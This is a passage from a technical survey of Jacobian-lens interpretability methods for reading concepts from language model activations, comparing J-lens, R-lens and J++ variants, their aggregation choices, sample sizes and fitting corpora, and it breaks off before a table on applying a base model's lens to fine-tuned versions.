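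The role of a word in the readout also depends on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 items that implied a concept without naming it, such as a sentence about croissants and the Louvre, which implies France. The model had to name the concept or, in a second version, name something else from the same category. Ablating the concept's J-lens vector at layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say the concept in both versions. Ablating it at layers 38 to 54 barely affected the first version, but in the second it made the model name the concept it was supposed to avoid about five times as often. "France" in the readout therefore seems to be information the model can use to avoid the word in the earlier layers, while in the later layers it is closer to an intention to say it.

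### One direction, many questions

If a model stores "France" in a general format, replacing it with "China" in the model's activations should work whatever the question. Gurnee and colleagues made this swap on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to those for China. They then tested four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions in each and 12 swaps per question. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40 per cent). Doubling the amount removed and added raised this to 101 (53 per cent).

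Success rates varied widely between categories. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded and none of the 48 number swaps did. Month swaps succeeded partially and animal swaps rarely. In most failures the model still gave the right answer for the original concept, often with the answer for the new concept lower in the ranking. This suggests that many swaps moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough.

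Swaps failed mostly when the original concept was only weakly present beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues measured this presence by the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector, which was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that the vectors for "three" or "four" do not match. The swap results cannot distinguish these possibilities.

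Even in the experiment where swaps of 21 and 42 succeeded, swapping the original operands, 4 and 17, had practically no effect. Results the model computes may enter the J-space more reliably than numbers given in the prompt, but a few arithmetic swaps are not enough to establish this.

As a control, *JLence* also applies the France-to-China swap to prompts about Germany, where it should have no effect. Each model below changed its answers about France as expected.

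| Model | Effect on the question about Germany's capital |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | "Berlin" fell from 48 to 0.8 per cent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Beijing" stayed at about 0.5 per cent |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | "Berlin", at 58 per cent, gave way to "Beijing", at 72 per cent |

In Gemma, swapping the France direction for the China direction worked as well on prompts about Germany as on prompts about France, so the edit was closer to replacing any European country with China. Directions for related countries probably overlap enough that swapping one affects the others. A correct answer after a swap shows that the direction matters, but a control like the Germany test is needed to show that it matters for France in particular.

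### Is the J-space part of a concept the part that counts?

The J-lens vector for a word may capture only a small part of how a model represents the concept. To find out how much the rest contributes, Gurnee and colleagues obtained concept vectors from averaged activations, without using the J-lens. They then split each vector into a J-space component and a remainder, and swapped concepts along one or the other.

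For verbal report, they used the concept vectors from the "Tell me about" prompts and asked the model to think of something in a category and name it. The J-space component, made of 16 J-lens vectors, accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of a concept vector's variance. For reasoning, they used 90 two-step prompts. To get a vector for each intermediate concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the mean over all the concepts. Here the J-space component used 25 J-lens vectors and typically explained 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

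| Swap along | Report: new concept in top five | Reasoning: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the words | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

As with the planted thoughts, the way the lens is built partly guarantees the report result. The comparison also scales the two parts to equal size. A component with 6 to 7 per cent of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so the scaling gives it nearly four times its natural weight relative to the remainder. The figures of 59 and 5 per cent therefore measure the effects of equally large changes, not how much each part contributes at its normal size.

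The reasoning result is stronger evidence for the lens, since the swapped word is not the word the model has to output. But swapping the remainder still changed the answer in more than a quarter of trials. Later layers might detect the new concept in the remainder and write it back into the J-space. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap while holding the original concept's J-space coordinates at their normal values, and the success rate fell to 6 per cent.

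This fits the idea that the remainder acts mostly through the J-space, but holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept at full strength. If the intermediate is China and the swap introduces France, the remainder points to France while the J-space still points to China. The 6 per cent result shows that the model usually follows the J-space when the two conflict, but not that the remainder would have so little effect if the J-space contained neither country.

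## How do the choices made in computing the average change the readout?

Two researchers can fit a Jacobian lens to the same model and text and get different matrices, because the definition doesn't settle where in the model the slopes end, whether changes in attention count, which token positions to include, or how to combine the results. Gurnee and colleagues compared five recipes on Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with a mean and with a median. They measured how well each recipe recovered known intermediate concepts, and how much the model's output changed when they ablated the resulting directions. The recipes gave fairly similar results. Later proposals change the calculation more substantially, with larger reported gains, mostly on open models.

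### The last layer and the attention pattern

The formula for the lens takes slopes all the way to the final layer, but the lens that Gurnee and colleagues used for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer earlier. They found that including the last layer in the backward pass sometimes added noise to the readouts, perhaps because that layer mostly calibrates next-token predictions. With mean aggregation, leaving it out slightly improved the recovery of intermediate concepts. The readout still applies the final normalisation and the unembedding, so this version skips the last layer in the same way that the logit lens skips all the remaining layers. Skipping only the last layer is a mild assumption, since the logit lens works well near the output.

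Attention raises a different problem. An attention head computes a weighted sum of information $v_j$ from the current and earlier positions, with weights $a_j$ that depend on the text. A small change upstream can alter both:

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad \Delta o \approx \sum_j a_j\,\Delta v_j + \sum_j v_j\,\Delta a_j$$

Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two positions, whose values are 1 and 5. A change that raises the first value by 0.1 raises the output by 0.09. If the same change also moves 0.05 of the weight from the first position to the second, the output rises by about 0.20 more, so most of the total increase comes from the shift in weight.

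An ordinary Jacobian includes both sums. Gurnee and colleagues also tried holding the attention weights fixed, which removes the second sum, and found that this can increase the causal effect of the directions. A plausible reason is that the positions a head attends to depend heavily on the rest of the prompt, so the slopes in that sum add little but noise to an average. However, with the weights fixed, the map would miss any direction whose only function is to steer attention towards some earlier word.

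### Present and later positions

The lens averages an activation's effects on the output at its own position and at later positions. Gurnee and colleagues tried each kind of effect separately, and report that their qualitative results are robust to such choices.

Yan and colleagues report such a comparison in Qwen3-8B. They fitted every lens on the same 200 examples and tested it on the six kinds of prompt that Gurnee and colleagues used. For each prompt, they counted the combinations of layer and position at which the lens's top ten tokens included the known intermediate concept. The table shows three of the six tasks and the overall average. Higher scores are better. The last four rows concern a different proposal, discussed below.

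| Pairs of positions included | Multi-step facts | Multilingual | Arithmetic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.58 | 40.07 | 12.82 | 18.71 |
| Same position only | 13.28 | 33.61 | 12.75 | 17.07 |
| Later positions only | 16.75 | 30.44 | 6.24 | 15.02 |
| Largest 50% | 15.58 | 38.53 | 12.56 | 18.60 |
| Largest 20% | 16.35 | 48.40 | 17.36 | 22.14 |
| Largest 10% | 15.78 | 47.38 | 18.26 | 22.00 |
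| Largest 1% | 13.26 | 31.56 | 11.82 | 16.45 |

Effects on later positions are enough to recover the intermediate step in multi-step facts, while arithmetic depends almost entirely on effects at the same position. Multilingual prompts need both. The choice of positions therefore changes which concepts the lens finds, even though the overall scores are fairly close.

Yan and colleagues hoped to separate two functions of the lens, predicting the next token and naming lasting concepts, by including or excluding same-position effects. But excluding these effects made the lens worse at both.

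### A sum or an average?

There is a related mismatch between the published formula and the code. The formula averages effects over later positions, whereas the reference implementation, *jacobian-lens*, adds them up. The two differ only in scale if every pair of positions counts equally, but we can also read the formula as averaging over the targets of each source first, and then over sources. Let $K_{t,t'}$ be the Jacobian from position $t$ to position $t'$ in a prompt with $T$ usable positions. The two calculations are then

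$$J^{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{t' \ge t} K_{t,t'}, \qquad J^{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{T-t+1}\sum_{t' \ge t} K_{t,t'}$$

The sum and the two-stage average weight effects differently. If the first 16 tokens of a 128-token prompt are left out, $T$ is 112. Same-position effects then make up 1.8 per cent of the terms in the sum, but get 4.7 per cent of the weight in the two-stage average, because the weight of a source near the end of the prompt is spread over few positions. The sum also gives more weight to early sources, which have more text after them.

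Suppose one direction has a slope of 1 on the output at its own position and no effect afterwards, while another has a slope of 0.05 at its own position and every later one. The two-stage average gives them nearly equal strengths of 0.047 and 0.05, while the sum gives 1 and 2.8. The code therefore gives more weight to lasting content than this reading of the formula would suggest, and more so the longer the prompts are.

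The mismatch probably matters little, because the main results of Gurnee and colleagues held even when only same-position effects were counted, which changes the weighting much more. But anyone comparing two lenses should check that both used the same convention, particularly if the prompts differed in length.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that the code also leaves out the first 16 positions because they act as attention sinks, meaning later positions attend to them heavily whatever they contain. *Anthropic's J-Lens* does the same. The settings in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* (undated), a collection of lenses for one large open model, leave out only the first four. Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from excluding the first several tokens, or from excluding positions where the next token is something like a comma.

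### Content that changes quickly

Adding up effects over later positions favours content that stays the same along the text. Ostrow and colleagues propose frequency-tuned lenses to pick out content that changes faster. We can illustrate the idea by giving the later positions weights that oscillate. In the notation of their theory, where $K_{c,\tau}$ is the Jacobian in context $c$ for an effect that arrives $\tau$ tokens later, a simple version is

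$$J_\omega = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\big[\cos(\omega\tau)\,K_{c,\tau}\big]$$

With $\omega = 0$, all the weights are 1 and we get the ordinary average. With $\omega = \pi$, they alternate between 1 and −1. An effect with slopes of 1, −1, 1 and −1 over four tokens then averages 1 instead of 0, and an effect with a slope of 1 at every token averages 0 instead of 1.

A lens of this kind might recover some of the grammatical information that the ordinary lens averages away. But it would lack the property that made the ordinary lens attractive for auditing, which is that a high-ranking word is one the activation consistently promotes. It would supplement the J-lens, and a researcher would have to choose the frequency.

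### Means, medians and outliers

The averaging method may also matter, because a few Jacobians can be much larger than the rest. In a mean over 1,000 prompts, one Jacobian a thousand times the usual size counts as much as all the others together. Gurnee and colleagues tried excluding prompts with unusually large Jacobians, excluding positions with unusually large activations, and taking the median of each matrix entry.

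The median has an obvious attraction, because it ignores effects that occur in only a few contexts. But it treats conflicting effects quite differently from the mean, as three of the earlier invented effects show:

| Effect across contexts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in every context | 2 | 2 |
| 20 in a tenth of contexts, 0 in the rest | 2 | 0 |
| 4 in three quarters of contexts, −4 in the rest | 2 | 4 |

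The median removes the rare effect, but it keeps the conflicting effect at full strength, ignoring the contrary contexts. It is also computed separately for each entry, so the result depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its activations. These are reasons to keep the mean, as is the small advantage that Gurnee and colleagues found for the mean with a penultimate target.

### Keeping only the largest Jacobians

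Yan and colleagues propose almost the opposite of removing outliers. They measure the strength of each pair of positions by the squared norm of its Jacobian, $\|K_{t,t'}\|^2$, which they call its energy.

In Qwen3-8B, a small share of pairs has most of the energy, and that share is smaller in layers closer to the output. In many of the strong pairs, the target position is the same as the source or close to it. Others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues regard the remaining pairs as noise, so they average only the strongest.

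As the table above shows, keeping the largest 20 per cent of pairs raised the overall score from 18.71 to 22.14, or about 18 per cent. Keeping 10 per cent did nearly as well. Keeping half made almost no difference, presumably because the weakest half adds little to the average, and keeping only 1 per cent was worse than no filter. Scores improved most for arithmetic, typos and association, and did not improve for multi-step facts.

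The measure behind these gains counts how many cells of the grid show the concept, so a lens can score higher by showing the same concept at more layers or positions without finding any concept that the ordinary lens missed. The result also comes from one model, and Yan and colleagues describe their work as still in progress.

Filtering by size also changes what the average represents. A standing disposition has to hold across contexts, but the filter keeps pairs only for having large effects. If large Jacobians come mainly from a particular kind of text, the filtered lens will reflect the model's dispositions in that kind of text. It would help to know which tokens the filter selects, and whether they include the attention sinks that other implementations leave out.

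### The R-lens

Each change so far selects or reweights ordinary slopes, but Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens*, replace the slopes themselves. They wanted to improve readouts in early layers, where the J-lens gives mostly fragments and unrelated words. They suspected that errors accumulate as the backward pass goes through every later layer to reach an early one.

The R-lens makes three changes to the backward pass so that the shares of the output assigned to the inputs add up to the whole output. The changes come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs in this way. Multiplying each input by its ordinary slope does not guarantee the right total. For $x^2$, the slope times the input is always twice the output.

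The first concerns normalisation. With $r(x)$ again for the size of a vector $x$, and leaving out the learned factors, the true Jacobian is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\frac{x}{r(x)} = \frac{1}{r(x)}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{x^\top x}\right)$$

Multiplying this Jacobian by $x$ gives zero. This is the correct slope, because lengthening a vector does not change its normalised version, but it makes the backward pass through a normalisation discard the activation's own direction. The R-lens treats $r(x)$ as a constant, so the Jacobian becomes $I/r(x)$, and multiplying it by $x$ gives the normalisation's actual output.

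The other two changes apply to the part of a layer that processes each position separately. In many models it computes two numbers from the activation, a gate $g$ and a value $u$, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a curved function:

$$y = g \cdot \text{sigmoid}(g) \cdot u$$

With $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, the output is 5.28. The ordinary slopes are 3.27 for $g$ and 1.76 for $u$. Multiplying each by its input and adding the results gives 11.83, more than twice the output. The R-lens holds the sigmoid constant at 0.88, which makes the gate linear, and then halves both slopes, because an ordinary derivative counts a product once for each of its factors. The slopes become 1.32 and 0.88, so each input contributes 2.64, and the contributions add up to the output of 5.28.

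Golden also held normalisation and the sigmoid constant, to get an almost exact map for a single input. Blank and colleagues leave attention unchanged and average the result over many prompts, so they still get one fixed matrix per layer. The changes add almost no compute to the fitting.

The J-lens and R-lens matrices have different meanings. A J-lens vector is an average slope, so it describes the effect of a small increase in the activation. The R-lens comes closer to measuring how much the current activation contributes to the output. These can have opposite signs. At $g = -2$, the slope of $g \cdot \text{sigmoid}(g)$ is −0.09, while the held sigmoid gives 0.12. A small nudge therefore won't necessarily make a word near the top of an R-lens list more likely, and the claim that R-lens directions matter in the model rests on experiments.

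### Evidence for the R-lens

Blank and colleagues tested the R-lens on multi-step facts, multilingual prompts, association, typos and poetry. At each layer they measured the share of known concepts among the top ten tokens, then averaged it over layers and tasks. They released the lenses in the collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* (undated), which includes Qwen models with 4 to 122 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 27 billion. They also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

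The R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens on the smallest model of each of the two types tested. On every other model it did better, both over the first half of the layers and over all of them. The advantage grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Some of the differences in individual examples are striking:

| Token read | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | "Japan" | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
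| "Jordan" (Michael) | "basketball" | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
| "aganst" | "against" | First at layer 4 | Never at this token |
| "Verona" | "Italy" | First around layer 5 | Ranked below 1,000 |

The R-lens lists also contained far fewer meaningless tokens in early layers. Many of the other tokens were the current word or one close to it, such as "fifth" at the word "fourth".

An early readout could reflect word association. "Sushi" and "Japan" often occur together, so the starting vector for one may already lean towards the other before the model has worked anything out. To test whether the directions matter, Blank and colleagues removed the direction for the intermediate concept at the second-to-last token of 30 multi-step questions and measured how far accuracy fell. On nearly all models, removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than removing J-lens or logit-lens directions.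 The exceptions were two of the smaller mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), when the researchers changed only the first half of the layers.

This is good evidence that the R-lens finds directions the model depends on. Blank and colleagues conclude that early layers contain verbalisable representations that the J-lens fails to show. The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion, for two reasons. Ablation is a weaker test than a coordinate swap, because it may also remove something else that overlaps with the direction. A concept may also be present and useful at layer 4 without yet being in a form that disposes the model to say it.

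Blank and colleagues also estimated how early a concept could be readable. They trained linear classifiers to tell apart ten concepts of one kind, such as ten athletes, and found the first layer at which the classifiers were almost always right. Concepts became readable closer to that layer with the R-lens than with the J-lens. Landmarks became readable with the R-lens even before that layer, so the classifiers give only a rough limit, as the researchers acknowledge.

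Most concepts that the R-lens finds early also appear in the J-lens later, so the R-lens mainly helps establish when a concept arises and adds less about whether it is there. The choice of lens also affects claims about how the model is organised. Blank and colleagues compared the geometry of the lens directions between layers of Qwen3.6-27B. The layers fell into bands within which the directions were arranged similarly, and there were four or five bands with the J-lens but only two or three with the R-lens. Some of the apparent boundaries between stages of processing may therefore come from the lens rather than the model.

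In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) provide an independent comparison on a different task, predicting which of a model's answers were wrong. They took published lists of words for doubt and certainty, mapped the words back through the averaged Jacobian, and subtracted the certainty directions from the doubt directions to get directions for four kinds of uncertainty. They then scored the activation at the end of the model's reasoning by how far it pointed towards doubt.

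They tried this at every layer of a Qwen3.5 model, using the R-lens and J-lens that Blank and colleagues released together, which differ only in the backward pass. The results for the two lenses rose and fell together across the layers, and the R-lens did no better than the J-lens in the early ones. The comparison used one random seed, but it suggests that the R-lens's benefit depends on the task. Combining dozens of words into one direction may average out the errors in individual J-lens vectors that the R-lens would otherwise correct. Early layers at that position may also not yet have gathered much information about the preceding reasoning, in which case no lens could find it there.

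### The J++ lens

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, observe that some source positions have very noisy slopes, which spoil an average that weights all positions equally. Their J++ lens sorts the positions by their activations before averaging.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes the calculation. At each layer, a standard clustering algorithm divides the activations into eight groups of similar ones, and the researchers average the Jacobians separately within each group. If $J_{\ell,i}$ is the average for group $i$ and $p_i$ is the fraction of source positions in that group, the ordinary lens is

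$$J_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{8} p_i\, J_{\ell,i}$$

The J++ lens replaces these fractions with learned weights, which can be negative:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}$$

It also uses the backward pass of the R-lens and filters spurious tokens out of the finished readout. The groups are used only during fitting. The result is again one matrix per layer, which a researcher can use exactly like the original.

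To learn the weights, Ayonrinde and Lindsey use questions with a labelled intermediate step. For example, one question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and the label is "heart". They keep only questions that the model answers correctly and adjust the weights so that the lens shows the labelled word. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups with poor readouts.

An invented example with two equally common groups shows how the weights can change which token ranks first. For some activation, the first group's matrix gives "heart" a score of 2 and a comma a score of 3. The second group's matrix gives them 0 and 6. The ordinary average gives 1 and 4.5, so the comma ranks first. With weights of 1 and 0, the scores are 2 and 3, and the comma still ranks first. With weights of 1 and −0.5, the scores are 2 and 0, so "heart" ranks first.

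The negative weight improves the list but makes the matrix harder to interpret. If the weights were non-negative and added up to one, the lens would still describe an average effect, over text in which some kinds of position are more common than usual. Because the lens subtracts one group's effects from another's, it is not an average over any body of text.

In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's evaluations, the J++ lens showed intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. They present this as an early result to share with colleagues. Since the J++ lens combines clustering, learned weights, a new backward pass and a token filter, the overall comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

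### Tuning a lens to find what researchers expect

The original J-lens has an advantage as evidence because researchers don't specify which words it should find. If "fraud" appears in its list while a model reads a set of accounts, the word comes from the model's activations and from slopes averaged over ordinary text. A lens fitted to labelled questions partly reflects researchers' ideas of how a model ought to solve those questions.

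A model may answer the question about chambers correctly by associating "pumps blood" and "chambers" with "four", without identifying the heart. The label is still "heart", so fitting rewards a lens for showing a step the model skipped. The tuned lens had a similar fault, since it learned to give the model's answer before the model had reached it. A lens trained on intermediate steps could learn to give the steps a careful person would take, even when the model didn't take them.

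The J++ lens has far less capacity than the tuned lens to learn associations, such as that blood goes with hearts. The tuned lens learns a whole matrix at each layer, whereas the J++ lens learns only eight weights, which can only make it favour some kinds of position over others. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* also provides some evidence that the improvement carries over to other uses. It found that the J++ lens helped to identify hidden behaviours unrelated to the labelled questions.

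Discarding whatever looks like noise could introduce a subtler bias, since some unintelligible readouts may be real content. If researchers judge a group of positions by whether it produces sensible nouns such as "heart" and "Mars", the weights in the average may suppress groups that reflect grammar, formatting or a category people have no word for. The cleaned list will be easier to read, but it will make the model's processing look more like human reasoning than it is.

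Choosing settings by their performance can also bias a comparison, even without labelled training. The R-lens has no learned weights, but for some mixture-of-experts models its makers tried several settings and kept the one that performed best. They chose the released lenses for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash this way. If the search used the same questions as the published comparison, it would inflate the R-lens's advantage on those models, including the largest advantage reported. The dense models all used the same three rules, so the comparisons on them are less open to this bias. Yan and colleagues also compared several cut-offs on the tasks they used to report the gain, but the similar results at 10 and 20 per cent suggest that the choice mattered little.

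Shared tests can help separate real improvement from selection. mischief (2026) points readers to one, WorkspaceBench, in *the logit lens zoo*, a guide to the many variants. But most of the measures used so far reward a lens for showing the right word and don't penalise it for showing a plausible word that the model isn't using. A useful control would be to tell the model that blood is pumped by an organ with four chambers, then ask how many chambers the organ has. The model can copy the number without identifying the organ. If a lens shows "heart" as strongly as it did on the original question, and swapping "heart" for another organ leaves the answer unchanged, the lens is picking up the topic of the sentence, and its readout on the original question is weaker evidence of an intermediate step.

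## How many prompts are needed, and of what kind?

The computation needed to fit a Jacobian lens grows in proportion to the number of prompts. Gurnee and colleagues fitted lenses to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on between 1 and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, and compared them using the same recovery and ablation tests they had used to compare recipes. Lenses fitted on as few as 10 sequences beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more data improved them modestly.

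Ten prompts are feasible even for the largest models, which is one reason Nanda prefers the J-lens to the logit lens in practice. At the speed reported in *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, ten prompts would take about an hour and a half on one machine.

### Why so few prompts can be enough

Suppose a direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 on every prompt, and randomly raises or lowers the score of "Tuesday" by 3. Over $n$ independent prompts, the average effect on "spider" stays at 2, while the average effect on "Tuesday" is typically about $3/\sqrt{n}$ from zero.

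| Independent prompts | "spider" | "Tuesday", typical distance from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.09 |

After ten prompts "spider" will usually rank above "Tuesday", but a readout ranks it against the whole vocabulary. If 100,000 other tokens behave like "Tuesday", about a thousand of them will average more than 2 over ten prompts by chance, and "spider" will be hard to pick out among them. Over 100 prompts, practically none will average that high. By this calculation ten prompts should be too few, yet they worked for Claude.

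Part of the answer may be that each prompt supplies more than one sample. Leaving out the first 16 tokens, a 128-token prompt has 112 source positions. They aren't independent, because positions in the same text share a topic and a style. If the effects at any two positions in a prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, and there are $m$ positions per prompt, the typical distance from zero becomes

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

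With ten prompts, 112 positions and a correlation of 0.2, this is 0.43, the same as for 48 independent samples. At that level, chance effects almost never exceed 2. The formula also implies that a prompt of any length counts as at most $1/\rho$ independent samples, which is five here. Many short prompts on different subjects therefore reduce noise better than a few long ones. The real number of useful samples is probably lower, since Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians.

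Heavy tails also weaken the estimate. Suppose a direction raises a word's score by 200 in one prompt out of a hundred and does nothing in the rest, for a true average of 2. A lens fitted on ten prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the effect, and if it does detect it, it will usually estimate the average at 20. Even with 1,000 prompts, the estimate is typically off by about 0.6. A small corpus can therefore be good enough for common effects but nearly useless for rare ones, and tests on ordinary factual questions would not reveal the difference.

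More data also can't remove an error that every prompt shares. In *J-Lens*, the failed replication on GPT-2 small, adding sequences barely helped. But leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the correct token's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still far behind the logit lens.

### Early layers need more prompts

*Anthropic's J-Lens* reports measurements on GPT-2 medium that fit the square-root rule. With $n$ prompts, the relative error of the matrix for layer $\ell$ was about $c_\ell/\sqrt{n}$, where $c_\ell$ is a constant for that layer. The constant was roughly four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so layer 4 needs about 16 times as many prompts to reach the same accuracy, or about 960 if 60 are enough for layer 20.

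The number of prompts affects the comparison between the J-lens and the R-lens. Every lens in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the collection that contains both, was fitted on only 25 prompts. If the large models in the collection behave like GPT-2 medium, a J-lens fitted on 25 prompts is about as noisy in its early layers as one fitted on one or two prompts is in its late layers. The R-lens was designed to reduce noise in early layers, so some of its advantage there might disappear with a larger corpus. Fitting both lenses on 1,000 prompts would show whether it does.

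Small samples don't explain all early-layer noise, however. The readouts from Claude were mostly noise in the first third of the layers even with 1,000 prompts. *Anthropic's J-Lens* points out that if the later layers are too nonlinear for any single matrix to approximate, the error will eventually stop falling no matter how large the corpus is.

### A stable matrix and a stable list

Most published checks compare matrices, but users of a lens read lists of words. A noisy matrix can still give a reliable top word, and the order of words further down the list can be unreliable even if the matrix is fairly accurate. For example, suppose three words have true scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, and the noise in each score is typically 0.3. The first word will almost always stay first, but the second and third will change places about 40 per cent of the time.

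The similarity of two matrices is also easy to overstate. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so part of any activation reaches the final layer unchanged, and every lens for the model includes this part. Suppose one lens sends (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) and another sends it to (1, −0.5). The cosine similarity of the results is 0.6. If we subtract the original (1, 0) from both, only the changes made by the later layers remain, and their cosine similarity is −1.

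*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes this problem in a real model. The lens directions of an untrained network had an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.509 with those of the fully trained one. Subtracting the part that passes straight through reduced the similarity to 0.008. The same project found that computing the matrix one layer away from the intended layer still gave a similarity of 0.96 with a published lens, close enough to 1 that the difference could easily be mistaken for sampling noise.

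Two lenses fitted on separate sets of 25 prompts had a similarity of 0.987. Two vectors of equal length with this similarity still differ by about 16 per cent of their length. Lenses for two points late in training, 1,814 steps apart, had a similarity of 0.9735. Anyone testing whether training has changed a lens therefore has to measure the noise from the choice of prompts first, since it may account for much of the apparent change.

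A running average can also seem to settle well before it is accurate, because after $n$ prompts its steps have shrunk in proportion to $1/n$ but its error only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The 40-prompt lens for DeepSeek Coder 1.3B in *jspace-lenses* had a final relative change of about 0.05. If that is the change caused by the last prompt, the Jacobian for that prompt differed from the average by about 40 × 0.05 = 2 times the size of the average. If the last prompt was typical, the error of the average is about $2/\sqrt{40}$, or 30 per cent.

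Other checks use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether directions that are similar to each other in one set are also similar in another. The two halves of the Inkling lens, with 125 prompts each, had a median CKA of 0.997 at the same layer. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) compared the layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, by CKA, using lenses fitted on 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts. A single prompt was enough to show a broad division between early and late layers, and the pattern at 100 prompts closely resembled the one at 1,000.

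These results suggest that small corpora are enough to describe how a model's layers are organised. They are weaker evidence about individual words, because rotating all the directions in a set together leaves CKA unchanged but could completely change which words match a given activation.

For reading words, 100 prompts seems a reasonable minimum. The documentation of *jacobian-lens* describes about 100 as usable, and *Jacobian Lens Playground*, an online tool for trying lenses, gives the same number for a first lens. *Anthropic's J-Lens* also tracked how often a lens's top five tokens agreed with those of a reference lens, which is closer to what users need. It found that early layers needed more prompts to reach agreement.

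### What kind of text?

Gurnee and colleagues also tried narrower kinds of text than their usual pretraining-like sample, but found no meaningful improvement. Most later lenses use WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) fits lenses on 1,000 WikiText prompts for several models, including the Mamba family, which carries information along the text with a recurrent memory instead of attention. solarkyle's *jspace lenses* also uses WikiText, for chat models that run on home computers.

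| Lens | Prompts | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | 1,000 | Similar to pretraining text |
| Wang and Reid | 1,000 | WikiText |
| *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, J-lens | 300 | WikiText |
| The same, J++ lens | 64 | WikiText |
| *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* | 250 | WikiText |
| solarkyle | 75–100 | WikiText |
| *jspace-lenses* | 40 | WikiText |
| *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* | 25 | The Pile, a mixed collection |

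Some of these pairings are odd. DeepSeek Coder is a programming model, but its lens averages over encyclopaedia articles. Many of the others are chat models, and their lenses average over text that contains no assistant turns.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the kind of text used to fit a lens matters less than one might expect. Wang and Reid fitted a lens for the residual stream of Mamba-2 on WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. These articles contain few misspellings or bare arithmetic expressions, yet the lens recovered many intermediate concepts on prompts that contain them. On a scale where 1 means that the right concept always ranks first, it scored 0.46 on arithmetic and 0.30 on typos, compared with 0.48 on multi-step facts. Wang and Reid did not fit a second lens on other text, so we can't tell how much better a broader corpus would have done.

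The choice of corpus should matter most for dispositions that appear only in certain settings. Suppose a direction raises the score of "sorry" by 3 whenever the model is answering a user and has no effect elsewhere. If 2 per cent of the corpus is chat, the average effect is 0.06, which is smaller than the noise left after 1,000 prompts in the earlier example. In a corpus of only chat, the average is 3. Both averages are correct, because the fitting corpus determines the contexts in which a disposition has to hold. An auditor who wants to know what a chat assistant is disposed to say has good reason to include chats, even if they don't help the lens find "spider".

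Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the word lists from lenses fitted separately on chat, code, different languages or long documents. Ostrow and colleagues sampled individual Jacobians from text including Wikipedia, Python code, mathematics and news, but they compared singular values, not word lists. The closest result is from Gurnee and colleagues, who found that narrower text brought no improvement on their tests. They don't break this down by type of text, and two lenses can get the same score on those tests while differing on the activations an auditor cares about.

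Long contexts are a particular concern, because a lens fitted on 128-token sequences omits any effect that arrives more than 127 tokens later. *REVEAL* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied ready-made lenses to transcripts of AI agents that work through many rounds of tool use. The readouts helped determine which moments were used to build steering directions, and the steered agents completed more tasks. But the lens supplied only one of the four measurements behind that choice, so the gain is weak evidence of the readouts' accuracy.

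### A base model's lens on its fine-tuned versions

Companies usually turn a base model into an assistant by further training, and a lens that worked for both would save a lot of computation. The most direct evidence comes from *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026). The researchers took a lens fitted on 616 sequences for the base version of Olmo 3 7B and applied it to three later versions: one trained on example answers (SFT), one trained further on preferences between answers (DPO), and the final release.

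They read layer 23 at 30 places where the model was about to write a carried digit in an addition, and again just before it wrote the result. They used the base model's averaged map throughout, but decoded its output in two ways, once with each version's own normalisation and unembedding and once with the base model's. The table gives the median rank of the token that came next.

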